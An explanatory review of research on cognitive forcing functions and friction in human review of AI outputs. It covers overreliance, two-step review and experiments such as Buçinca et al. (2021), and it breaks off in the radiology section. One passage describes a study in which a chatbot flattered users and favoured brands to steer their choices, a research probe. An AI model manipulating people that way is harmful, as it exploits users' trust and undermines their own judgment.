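# Cognitive forcing functions and deliberate friction in human review of AI outputs

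## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs

In many organisations, an AI system proposes a decision and a human reviewer must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Reviewers often approve outputs that are wrong. To prevent this, designers of review systems add friction, meaning any step, delay or demand deliberately placed between an AI output and its acceptance. A cognitive forcing function is friction at the moment of decision that makes the reviewer reason about the case. For example, the software may hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered their own, or refuse an approval without a written reason.

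Suppose an insurer uses a model to read household claims and recommend whether to pay or refuse each one. A reviewer sees the recommendation beside the claim file and clicks to confirm or overturn it. She has 200 claims a day, and reading a file properly takes about three minutes, so reading all of them would take ten hours. The model is right on four claims in five. In her first week she reads most of the files, and four times in five she confirms the recommendation, as she would have done without reading the file. Nobody tells her about the mistakes she let through. A claim the insurer paid in error may never come to light, and a customer with a good claim may give up. She does notice the length of the queue. After a month she glances at each file for anything odd and confirms, and the log still shows a human approval for every claim.

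Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts. If 40 of 200 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer accepts 28 of those 40, her overreliance is 70%. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right. If she rejects 8 of the 160 right recommendations, her underreliance is 5%. Automation bias, an older term, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It is one of several causes of overreliance, since a reviewer can also accept a wrong output because she never opened the file and so had no contrary evidence to weigh.

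### Counting both kinds of mistake

Friction can move both rates at once, so it helps to have a formula that combines them. Write *a* for the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. Then:

final accuracy = *a* × (share right when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (share right when the AI is wrong)

In a two-way choice such as pay or refuse, the share of correct AI outputs that reviewers accept is one minus underreliance, and the share of wrong outputs that they correct is one minus overreliance. With more than two possible answers, the share they correct can be lower than one minus overreliance, because a reviewer may reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.

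The claims reviewer's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82, or 164 claims out of 200. The insurer then adds a forcing function, and she becomes more suspicious. Her overreliance falls from 70% to 50%, and her underreliance rises from 5% to 10%. Her accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82, because she catches 8 more of the model's errors (20 instead of 12) but also overturns 8 more right recommendations (16 instead of 8).

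If the AI is right a fraction *a* of the time, each added percentage point of underreliance cancels *a*/(1 − *a*) points of reduced overreliance. That is four points when the AI is right 80% of the time and nineteen when it is right 95% of the time, so friction that makes people warier of all outputs gets harder to justify as the AI improves. The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, although an insurer or a hospital may well consider some worse than others. Still, an experiment that reports only a fall in overreliance doesn't show whether decisions improved.

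### How often people accept wrong answers

Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured what people do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In the best-known item of the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short rationale in both cases.

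Participants opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who worked alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

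Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The data clearly show that participants adopted the chatbot's wrong answers, but are weaker evidence that they did so with little scrutiny. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that the puzzle tempts people to give, so some participants may have worked the problem through, made the same error and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm than the 80% adoption rate, since many of the people who followed the bad advice would have answered wrongly without it.

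Access to the chatbot could also improve accuracy overall. If the chatbot is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, average accuracy with access is 71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) percent, which exceeds the unaided 45.8 percent once *a* is above about 0.36. This assumes people would have behaved the same way with a better or worse chatbot, which the experiments didn't test. But it shows that people can rely far too heavily on a chatbot and still be more accurate overall than they would be without it. Shaw similarly told the science news site PsyPost that AI improves judgment in many settings and that the difficulty is knowing when it does (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). He also said the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but don't fully map how people use AI outside the laboratory.

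Reviewers usually work under time pressure, which the second experiment tested by limiting some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. The limit did not detectably increase how often people followed wrong advice (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it).

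In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) measured whether people would rather give no answer at all, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they did not know. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

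In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone asked for it, which is closer to a reviewer's situation. With no money at stake, people declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% of the time with it. In the unpaid conditions combined, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so the advice must have displaced some answers that people would have got right by themselves. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the one experiment that asked about it.

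This matters because many review systems rely on the reviewer to pass difficult cases to someone else, which she can only do if she notices that she does not know the answer. The film questions probably exaggerate the effect, because the AI was wrong nearly every time by design. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same degree when the AI is usually right. With a reliable AI, fewer refusals to answer would often be sensible.

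### Two accounts of overreliance

Psychologists in the tradition of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). On this dual-process account, a reviewer applies rules of thumb, such as "the system is usually right", until something interrupts her. If the account is right, interrupting her with a forced pause or a demand for her own answer should reduce overreliance, even if checking is as laborious as before and nobody pays her more for it. An explanation from the AI does not interrupt her. She can take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence, or the explanation can anchor her more firmly to an answer she has already seen.

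The rival account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, and engage when it is worth it. They may engage by doing the task alone or by verifying the AI's answer. In symbols that the paper does not use, a reviewer checks an output when

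(1 − *a*) × *d* × *B* > *c*

where *a* is now the AI's accuracy as she believes it to be, *d* is the chance that a check would expose an error, *B* is what catching the error is worth to her, and *c* is the cost of the check. For the claims reviewer *c* is three minutes, and *B* may be close to nothing, since no one ever tells her which claims she got wrong. Her slide into routine approval needs no lapse of attention to explain it.

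On this cost-benefit account, friction works only if it changes how the reviewer weighs checking the output against relying on it. A compulsory 30-second wait might do nothing if she spends it looking at her phone. But if the claim file is open in front of her, reading it adds less time to the review because she has to wait anyway. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing functions work by making it harder to simply rely on the AI, but they did not test this.

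Vasconcelos and colleagues did test the account's prediction about explanations, which is that an explanation should help only where it makes checking the AI's answer take much less effort than working alone. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that in many of those experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For instance, someone who has to answer a question about a passage gains little from a paragraph of AI reasoning that she must check against the same passage.

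The experiments varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. People had to find the true exit of a maze from four candidates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI only named an exit. In others it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50 × 50 grid. When the explanation was a written list of moves ("left, up, right"), which takes patience to trace, people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory condition with 15 participants, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero.

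In a further experiment, participants could give up money to make the task easier. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, so they evidently had some sense of when an explanation was worth paying for.

These results explain much of why explanations help reviewers less than expected in practice. In a maze, an explanation is a complete proof, so a reviewer can see where a bad one fails. Most AI explanations don't allow this kind of check. A list of the main factors in refusing a claim can look orderly even when the refusal is wrong, so the reviewer still has to open the file to find out.

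If people do weigh effort against reward, paying them for accuracy should help, and all three research groups tried it. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either one cent or 50 cents for each maze solved and found less overreliance at the higher rate. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. Participants overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right advice 92.2% of the time, up from 87.6%. Overreliance and underreliance both fell, a better result than the claims reviewer's in the worked example.

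That result calls for caution for two reasons. Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered, and most reviewers get no feedback. Participants also tried harder. Accuracy on the puzzle that each participant solved without the chatbot rose from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was wrong, paid participants still solved only 45.5%, almost 19 points below what paid participants managed alone.

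Marcoccia and colleagues set up a sharper version of the choice. In the paid conditions of three experiments a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong answer cost ten cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing, so answering made sense only for someone who thought herself more likely right than wrong. Where people could choose whether to ask the AI, those with money at stake asked for its help less often (4.53 times in six questions against 5.27 in one experiment). The share of right answers among people with AI rose in all three experiments:

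| Experiment | Right answers with AI, unpaid | Right answers with AI, paid | "I don't know" with AI, paid | "I don't know" without AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, stakes explained once | 10% | 17% | 2% | 21% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | 11% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| AI answer always on screen | 7% | 14% | 7% | 39% |

Having money at stake barely restored people's willingness to decline questions. In the first of these experiments, people with AI and money at stake were right on 17% of the questions and declined 2%, which works out to a loss of about six cents a question. They could have lost nothing by declining every time. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, and answering is the correct decision for someone who really believes she has a 73.5% chance of being right. The cost-benefit account fits this result only if we allow that people may put badly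 wrong numbers into the comparison, in which case raising *B* does little for a reviewer who is mistaken about *a*.

The two accounts are less opposed than they first appear. A dual-process theorist can explain the payment results by treating a bonus as a reason to engage System 2, and Vasconcelos and colleagues present their own account of forcing functions as another way to interpret the same findings. Individual differences do not decide between the accounts either. Shaw and Nave found that people with a high Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, did better when the chatbot was wrong, which is consistent with both accounts. Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find a similar difference in how much explanations helped people on the hardest mazes. For a designer, the disagreement that matters is whether an interruption helps when it does not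 change the effort of checking.

### The medical origin of forcing functions

Researchers on human–AI decisions took the idea of the forcing function from clinical diagnosis. Pat Croskerry, a professor of medical education at Dalhousie University, described it in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them through metacognition, the habit of watching one's own reasoning. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that a doctor adopts in advance for a situation that tends to mislead. For instance, a doctor who finds one fracture in an X-ray makes herself look for a second before she stops. A checklist puts such rules on paper. In a diagnostic time-out, the team takes a planned pause before committing to a diagnosis and asks what else could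 explain the findings. Croskerry and two co-authors (2013) still gave forcing functions an important place among the ways to counter bias, but warned that many of the obstacles to changing how doctors think are themselves biases.

There was little evidence that these strategies reduced errors. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes "mixed success" in laboratory settings. A mnemonic checklist improved medical students' diagnoses in case scenarios, and in a randomised trial on paediatric bipolar disorder, mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer mistakes on written cases. But training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases, and one of the favourable findings was only that emergency medicine residents reported knowing more about cognitive strategies after a simulation and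 a lecture. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, views the research on bias training more favourably, as mixed but tending towards a benefit, though across a variety of outcome measures.

Most studies in this literature use written cases. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial with doctors and other medical professionals, in which the main outcome was the error rate on vignettes that the researchers had designed to induce a bias. Doctors who do well on a vignette when they know they are being tested may not do as well on a busy night shift.

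The medical results are also an imperfect guide to AI review. They may understate the benefit of friction, because much of this research tested teaching. A doctor who has learned a forcing strategy must remember to use it when she feels no doubt, and nothing stops her from carrying on without it, whereas software can make the step unavoidable. But the tempting answer in diagnosis comes from the doctor's own intuition, while the reviewer's appears on a screen, fluently worded and usually right. Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions against that kind of answer in 2021.

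## The first test of forcing designs with AI advice, and later results

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to make each meal lower in carbohydrates. Participants had to remove the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, then replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

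The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing the next largest source, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. For a plate of rice, salmon and broccoli, for example, such an AI would miss the rice and suggest substitutes for the broccoli.

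Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, which consisted of the ingredients it had recognised and four possible substitutes, each with the carbohydrate it would save and its similarity in flavour. A second explanation design added the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. Three forcing designs used the same explanation but changed when people saw it:

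- Answer first: the participant made both choices alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- On request: the suggestion stayed hidden unless the participant clicked a button to see it.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant used two designs. For each design, 12 questions counted, and the AI was wrong on three of them. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the top performer in each batch earned a $3 bonus. The researchers dropped 49 people who, on more than 55% of the questions, had chosen to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. This is a sensible way to clean online data, but it excludes the people most like a reviewer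 who has stopped looking, and an insurer cannot exclude such reviewers from its results.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Forcing designs raised the figure to 27%, closing a little under half of the gap.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
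|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: accepted the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: accepted the AI's full suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |
| All questions: right ingredient to remove | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All questions: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Overreliance fell clearly, from 64% to 48%, in the choice of which ingredient to remove. In the full decision it fell from 30% to 26%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. The results differ partly because some participants removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly named but picked their own replacement. The first measure counts this as overreliance, and the second counts it as an independent mistake. By subtraction, such cases made up about a third of the decisions in the explanation designs. The evidence that forcing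 reduces overreliance therefore comes from the choice of ingredient to remove, although the share of fully correct decisions also rose.

These figures pool the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. That is weak evidence that they work equally well, because the experiment could have missed a considerable difference between them. Judging from the number of decisions in the analysis, only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions.

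Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs when they reported the comparison with explanations, so their results also don't settle whether the dual-process or the cost-benefit account better explains overreliance. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice that the rice was missing. Checking took little effort in every design, yet people shown the explanation at once seldom caught the error. A benefit from the 30-second wait alone would favour the dual-process account, because the wait changed neither the explanation nor the photograph. But the cost-benefit account could also explain such a benefit, because people who have to wait anyway give up less by studying the photograph.

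### Why overall accuracy did not improve

Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing. The accuracy formula shows where the gain went. Buçinca and colleagues tabulated accuracy on all questions and on those where the AI was wrong, so accuracy on the remaining three-quarters follows by arithmetic:

- with explanations: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%
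- with forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

People with forcing must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right. This was the case on three-quarters of the questions, so it lowered their overall score by 3.75 points. Their 19-point gain on the other quarter raised it by 4.75, which leaves the one-point difference in the table. Because the published means are rounded, the true drop could be anywhere between about 3 and 7 points, and the sampling error is larger than the rounding error.

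Each design could plausibly cause that loss. Someone who answers first may keep a wrong answer after seeing a correct suggestion, someone who has to wait for advice may settle on an answer before it appears, and someone who has to ask for advice may not ask. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

If people behaved the same way with a more or less accurate AI, forcing would not change their accuracy on this task when the AI was right about 79% of the time. If the AI was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy by two to three percentage points. These figures are calculated from uncertain means and are not forecasts, but they show that the experiment was close to the point where forcing starts to reduce accuracy.

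Both groups also scored much lower than the AI, which would have scored 75% alone. This shortfall must come from questions where the AI was right and participants chose a different answer. By the same calculation, participants with forcing lost about 25 percentage points relative to the AI on those questions and gained only about 7 by correcting its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to overreliance, but someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored exactly 75%. Overreliance does explain why people with the AI did worse than people without it on questions where the AI was wrong.

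### How people rated the designs, and who benefited

On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). Average ratings with forcing were slightly lower for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system frequently (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants did not find the task harder with forcing than with explanations, and they found it hardest with no AI.

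Later papers often cite a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The evidence for this comes mainly from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted the system more or wanted to use it more were less accurate. People who found the task more difficult were better at identifying the ingredient. These correlations do not necessarily measure how much forcing makes people like a system less. Someone inclined to trust an AI will probably rate it highly and follow its wrong advice under any design, which alone would produce a negative correlation between trust and accuracy.

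Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing would mostly help people who already like to think hard. They measured Need for Cognition with four questions and split the participants at the median. The results on questions where the AI was wrong were:

| | High scorers: explanations | High scorers: forcing | Low scorers: explanations | Low scorers: forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
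| Accepted the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Both choices right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

High scorers improved significantly on all three measures. Low scorers improved significantly at finding the right ingredient, by 17 points compared with the high scorers' 21, but their gains on the other two measures were not significant. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing benefits high scorers more and might widen the gap between the two groups.

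The evidence for that conclusion is weak. An effect can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even when the difference between the groups is not significant. High scorers gained 9 points on fully correct decisions, and low scorers gained 3. The standard error of that six-point difference is about four points, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors that treats the four means as independent. The data are therefore compatible with either a real difference between the groups or none. High scorers also accepted more of the AI's wrong ingredients when they saw explanations, which is odd if Need for Cognition protects people. Low scorers more often made a mistake different from the AI's.

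People who scored high on Need for Cognition, the appetite for hard thinking, liked forcing less than explanations, trusted it less and found it more complex, while low scorers' ratings barely changed. The researchers therefore suggest that low scorers might accept stricter designs and gain more from them, but they did not test such designs. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* later cited the 2021 result among its reasons for studying Need for Cognition.

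### What later experiments found

Some later accounts misdescribe the designs tested in the 2021 experiment. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested forcing questions about AI-written plans, write that Buçinca and colleagues required people to consider explicitly why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the reported designs did this, so an organisation that makes reviewers write down objections to each output cannot cite the 2021 result as evidence that the practice works. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes the designs as a checklist or a timer that stops people answering too quickly, but the experiment had no checklist, and its timer delayed the AI's suggestion.

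The clearest contrary result comes from psychiatry, where *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had noted that the effect of forcing strategies on decisions was unexplored. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies (n = 373). According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among participants low in Need for Cognition. The summary does not give effect sizes, and a null result can mean that forcing did nothing or that its effect was too small to detect.

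Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, compared three forcing designs on written answers. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer eight questions about its personnel policies, such as leave and health insurance. For each question, participants had the relevant policy document and a language model's draft answer, which they could keep, edit or replace. Four of the drafts were hallucinations, plausible answers that the document did not support. The researchers assigned each participant one forcing design and used it for half of that participant's questions. One design made participants write an answer before seeing the draft, another made them read the document before seeing the question, and the third highlighted the passages most similar to the draft.

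Raters who did not know which design was in use scored the final answers on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. Scores averaged 5.77 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated. None of the three designs significantly reduced this drop. Scores were somewhat higher overall with forcing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079).

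However, participants showed little overreliance for forcing to reduce. They used some part of a hallucinated draft in only about 13% of cases, compared with 92% for sound drafts. The instructions had warned them that the AI might be wrong and told them to check its answers against the document. With 34 people and so few failures, even a useful forcing design could easily show no effect, so the result is weak evidence against forcing.

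It does show how answering first can fail. One participant wrote that they did not have the information the customer wanted, then saw the AI's unsupported answer and submitted a version of it. Others only partly accepted the AI's correct answer, combining it with their own wrong draft even though the two conflicted. For example, an answer about paying for personal travel could say that the corporate credit card was fine and then explain how to book with a personal card.

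Ashktorab and colleagues also suspected a carry-over effect. On questions where forcing was switched off, people who usually had to write first used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for people in the highlighting group. They suggest that people compensated for the earlier effort by relying on the AI when they could. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so this is a conjecture, but it would matter to anyone planning to add friction to only some of a reviewer's cases.

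Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested added friction with a chatbot that tried to steer people in conversations about planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. The chatbot used manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand, before making a recommendation. Each of the five groups had 30 people. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0% of them, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates.

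The required response therefore added no detectable benefit to the warning and may have reduced the warning's benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues hypothesise that composing a reply competes for the attention a person needs to scrutinise the chatbot's message. They did not measure attention, and groups of 30 were too small to show whether the reply did harm. The experiment also differs from the 2021 one because it tested a response to a warning, and many of the recommendations were loaded rather than plainly false.

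### What could explain the difference

The format of the task is one possible explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that experiments on overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong options. In the meal task, a participant who noticed the missing rice could fix the error by picking another item from a list. A person reviewing text can be partly wrong in more ways, as the personnel answers show. But task format is a less convincing explanation for the psychiatric result, since a judgment about the risk of violence can also be a choice among fixed options.

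Motivation could matter too. The Mechanical Turk workers had little at stake beyond a small chance of a bonus. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may be more willing to put up with friction, whereas people using consumer products usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. But people can accept a design without catching more errors. Motivation may also affect results, since forcing failed particularly among people low in Need for Cognition in the psychiatric experiment. In the meal experiment, though, low scorers did improve at finding the ingredient, so motivation alone does not explain why the two experiments' results differed.

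A related experiment on mental health emergencies suggests that expertise gives little protection against biased AI recommendations. In the experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, participants kept to their original, unbiased decisions, so changing the form of the advice worked there without any added friction.

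The kind of AI error seems the most promising explanation. In the meal task, each mistake was visible in the case itself, because the rice was in the photograph but missing from the AI's list. A biased recommendation may not be visible in a single case. Sending the police to one distressed man can look defensible on the facts of his case, and the bias appears only when someone compares his treatment with that of similar men. The chance that a check exposes the error, *d* in the cost-benefit inequality, is high for the missing rice and may be close to zero for a biased recommendation. Making a reviewer think longer about one case does not help her see a pattern across cases.

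One difficulty with this explanation is that people in the emergency experiment made unbiased decisions without advice, so a reviewer who answers first should start from an unbiased position. She may still have little reason to keep to it. If a case is ambiguous and she only slightly favours medical help, a confident recommendation to call the police could change her mind, and she would have no plain fact like the missing rice to weigh against it. An experiment could test this by giving the same people both kinds of error under the same forcing designs.

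Before adding friction, an organisation can make a simpler check by giving its reviewers a sample of cases the AI got wrong, with the AI's answers hidden. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of such cases, so extra thought could have corrected some of the AI's errors. If claims reviewers working alone get only one in ten right, thinking harder about the AI's answer is unlikely to help them much. They probably need better evidence in the file or a different kind of advice.

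## Requiring the reviewer's own judgment first

Where reviewers can do a task reasonably well unaided, a designer can make them do it by asking for their answer before showing the AI's. This procedure is two-step review. For the claims reviewer, each case would go as follows:

1. The software shows her the claim file without the model's recommendation.
2. She enters "pay" or "refuse", and the software locks the entry so that she cannot overwrite it later.
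3. The model's recommendation appears beside her answer.
4. She keeps her answer or revises it, and the log stores both versions.

In one-step review, the reviewer sees the file and the recommendation together and answers once. The answer-first design in the 2021 meal experiment was a two-step review.

Two-step review is meant to counter anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees or gives pulls her final judgment toward it. In one-step review, the anchor is the AI's answer. Two-step review replaces it with the reviewer's own answer, so whether it helps depends on which of the two is more often right.

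### Measuring how far advice moves a judgment

When the answer is a number, researchers measure the influence of advice with this ratio:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the claims reviewer estimates the cost of storm damage to a roof at $4,000, then sees the model's estimate of $6,000 and settles on $4,600. Her weight of advice is (4,600 − 4,000) / (6,000 − 4,000) = 0.3, so she moved 30% of the way towards the model's figure. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the model's. Her final figure is $1,400 too low if the repair costs $6,000 and $600 too high if it costs $4,000.

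How far she should move depends on how accurate each estimate is. If both are right on average and their errors are independent, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is the variance of her errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the two estimates are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the model's typical error is half the size of hers, its variance is a quarter of hers and the best weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A low weight of advice therefore isn't in itself a sign of good review.

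The measure comes from judge-advisor research, in which one person (the judge) gives an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. People in these experiments usually move less toward the advice than they should. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 from Soll and Larrick (2009). It also cites higher averages for advice from algorithms, including 0.45 in one set of experiments and 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk.

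An average weight of 0.3 can describe a group in which everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, or one in which 30% adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. When the advice conflicts with a reviewer's yes-or-no answer, the weight is either 0 or 1, so the average is the share of conflicting answers that reviewers reverse. In one-step review, reviewers give no initial answer, so researchers can't calculate the weight and have to compare groups instead.

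### The veterinary radiology experiment

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues compared the two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Eleven used the one-step procedure and eight used the two-step procedure. Each radiologist read 40 X-ray images of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding, and the software displayed a red flag if the score was 60% or higher.

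The researchers based the correct answers on labels that 10 to 13 radiologists had given each image earlier, and counted a finding as present if at least half of them had identified it. They deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists disagreed. They also separately analysed the findings that radiologists were least likely to dispute, because the labels for those findings are the most reliable.

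| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding that the AI did not flag | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on low-dispute findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on low-dispute findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The one-step group followed the AI more often than the two-step group, both when it was right and when it was wrong. On low-dispute findings, overreliance was 38% in one-step review and 34% in two-step review, while underreliance was 4% in one-step review and 6% in two-step review. By the accuracy formula, two-step review would be more accurate at these rates only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, and at that level one-step review would be about 1.6 percentage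 points more accurate.

Overall accuracy is a weak measure here because it weights all mistakes equally and because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, better than either group.

The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the threshold for a red flag. A finding the AI scores at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. In the one-step group, radiologists reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below. In the two-step group, they reported 40% and 25%. Fogliato and colleagues fitted lines to the full data and estimated the jump at the threshold at 24 percentage points in one-step review and 11 in two-step review, a statistically significant difference. The two-step group gave its first answers before any flag appeared and rarely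 changed them, so much of its jump probably reflects differences between the findings. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore the better estimate of the flag's added influence in one-step review.

The experiment was small, and most of its other differences are uncertain. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They used one-sided tests for agreement and a significance threshold of 0.1, so the difference between 71% and 65% (p = 0.07) counts as significant, but it would not at the usual 0.05 threshold. Accuracy when the AI was wrong differed by four points, but the two figures have standard errors of two and four points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

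Median times per image were 139 and 152 seconds in the two groups, and the means were 189 and 191. The researchers had expected two-step review to take considerably longer. However, individual radiologists' average times ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six, so a group of 19 could be too small to reveal a real slowdown. The two-step group did feel slower. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the AI made them faster, they gave an average rating of 2.5, compared with 4.2 in the one-step group.

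### Why a better AI also loses influence

The two-step group changed only 70 of its 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's answers. Radiologists added a finding that the AI had flagged in 47 cases and withdrew one that it had not flagged in 18. These 65 changes make up about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI, which corresponds to an average weight of advice of 0.05.

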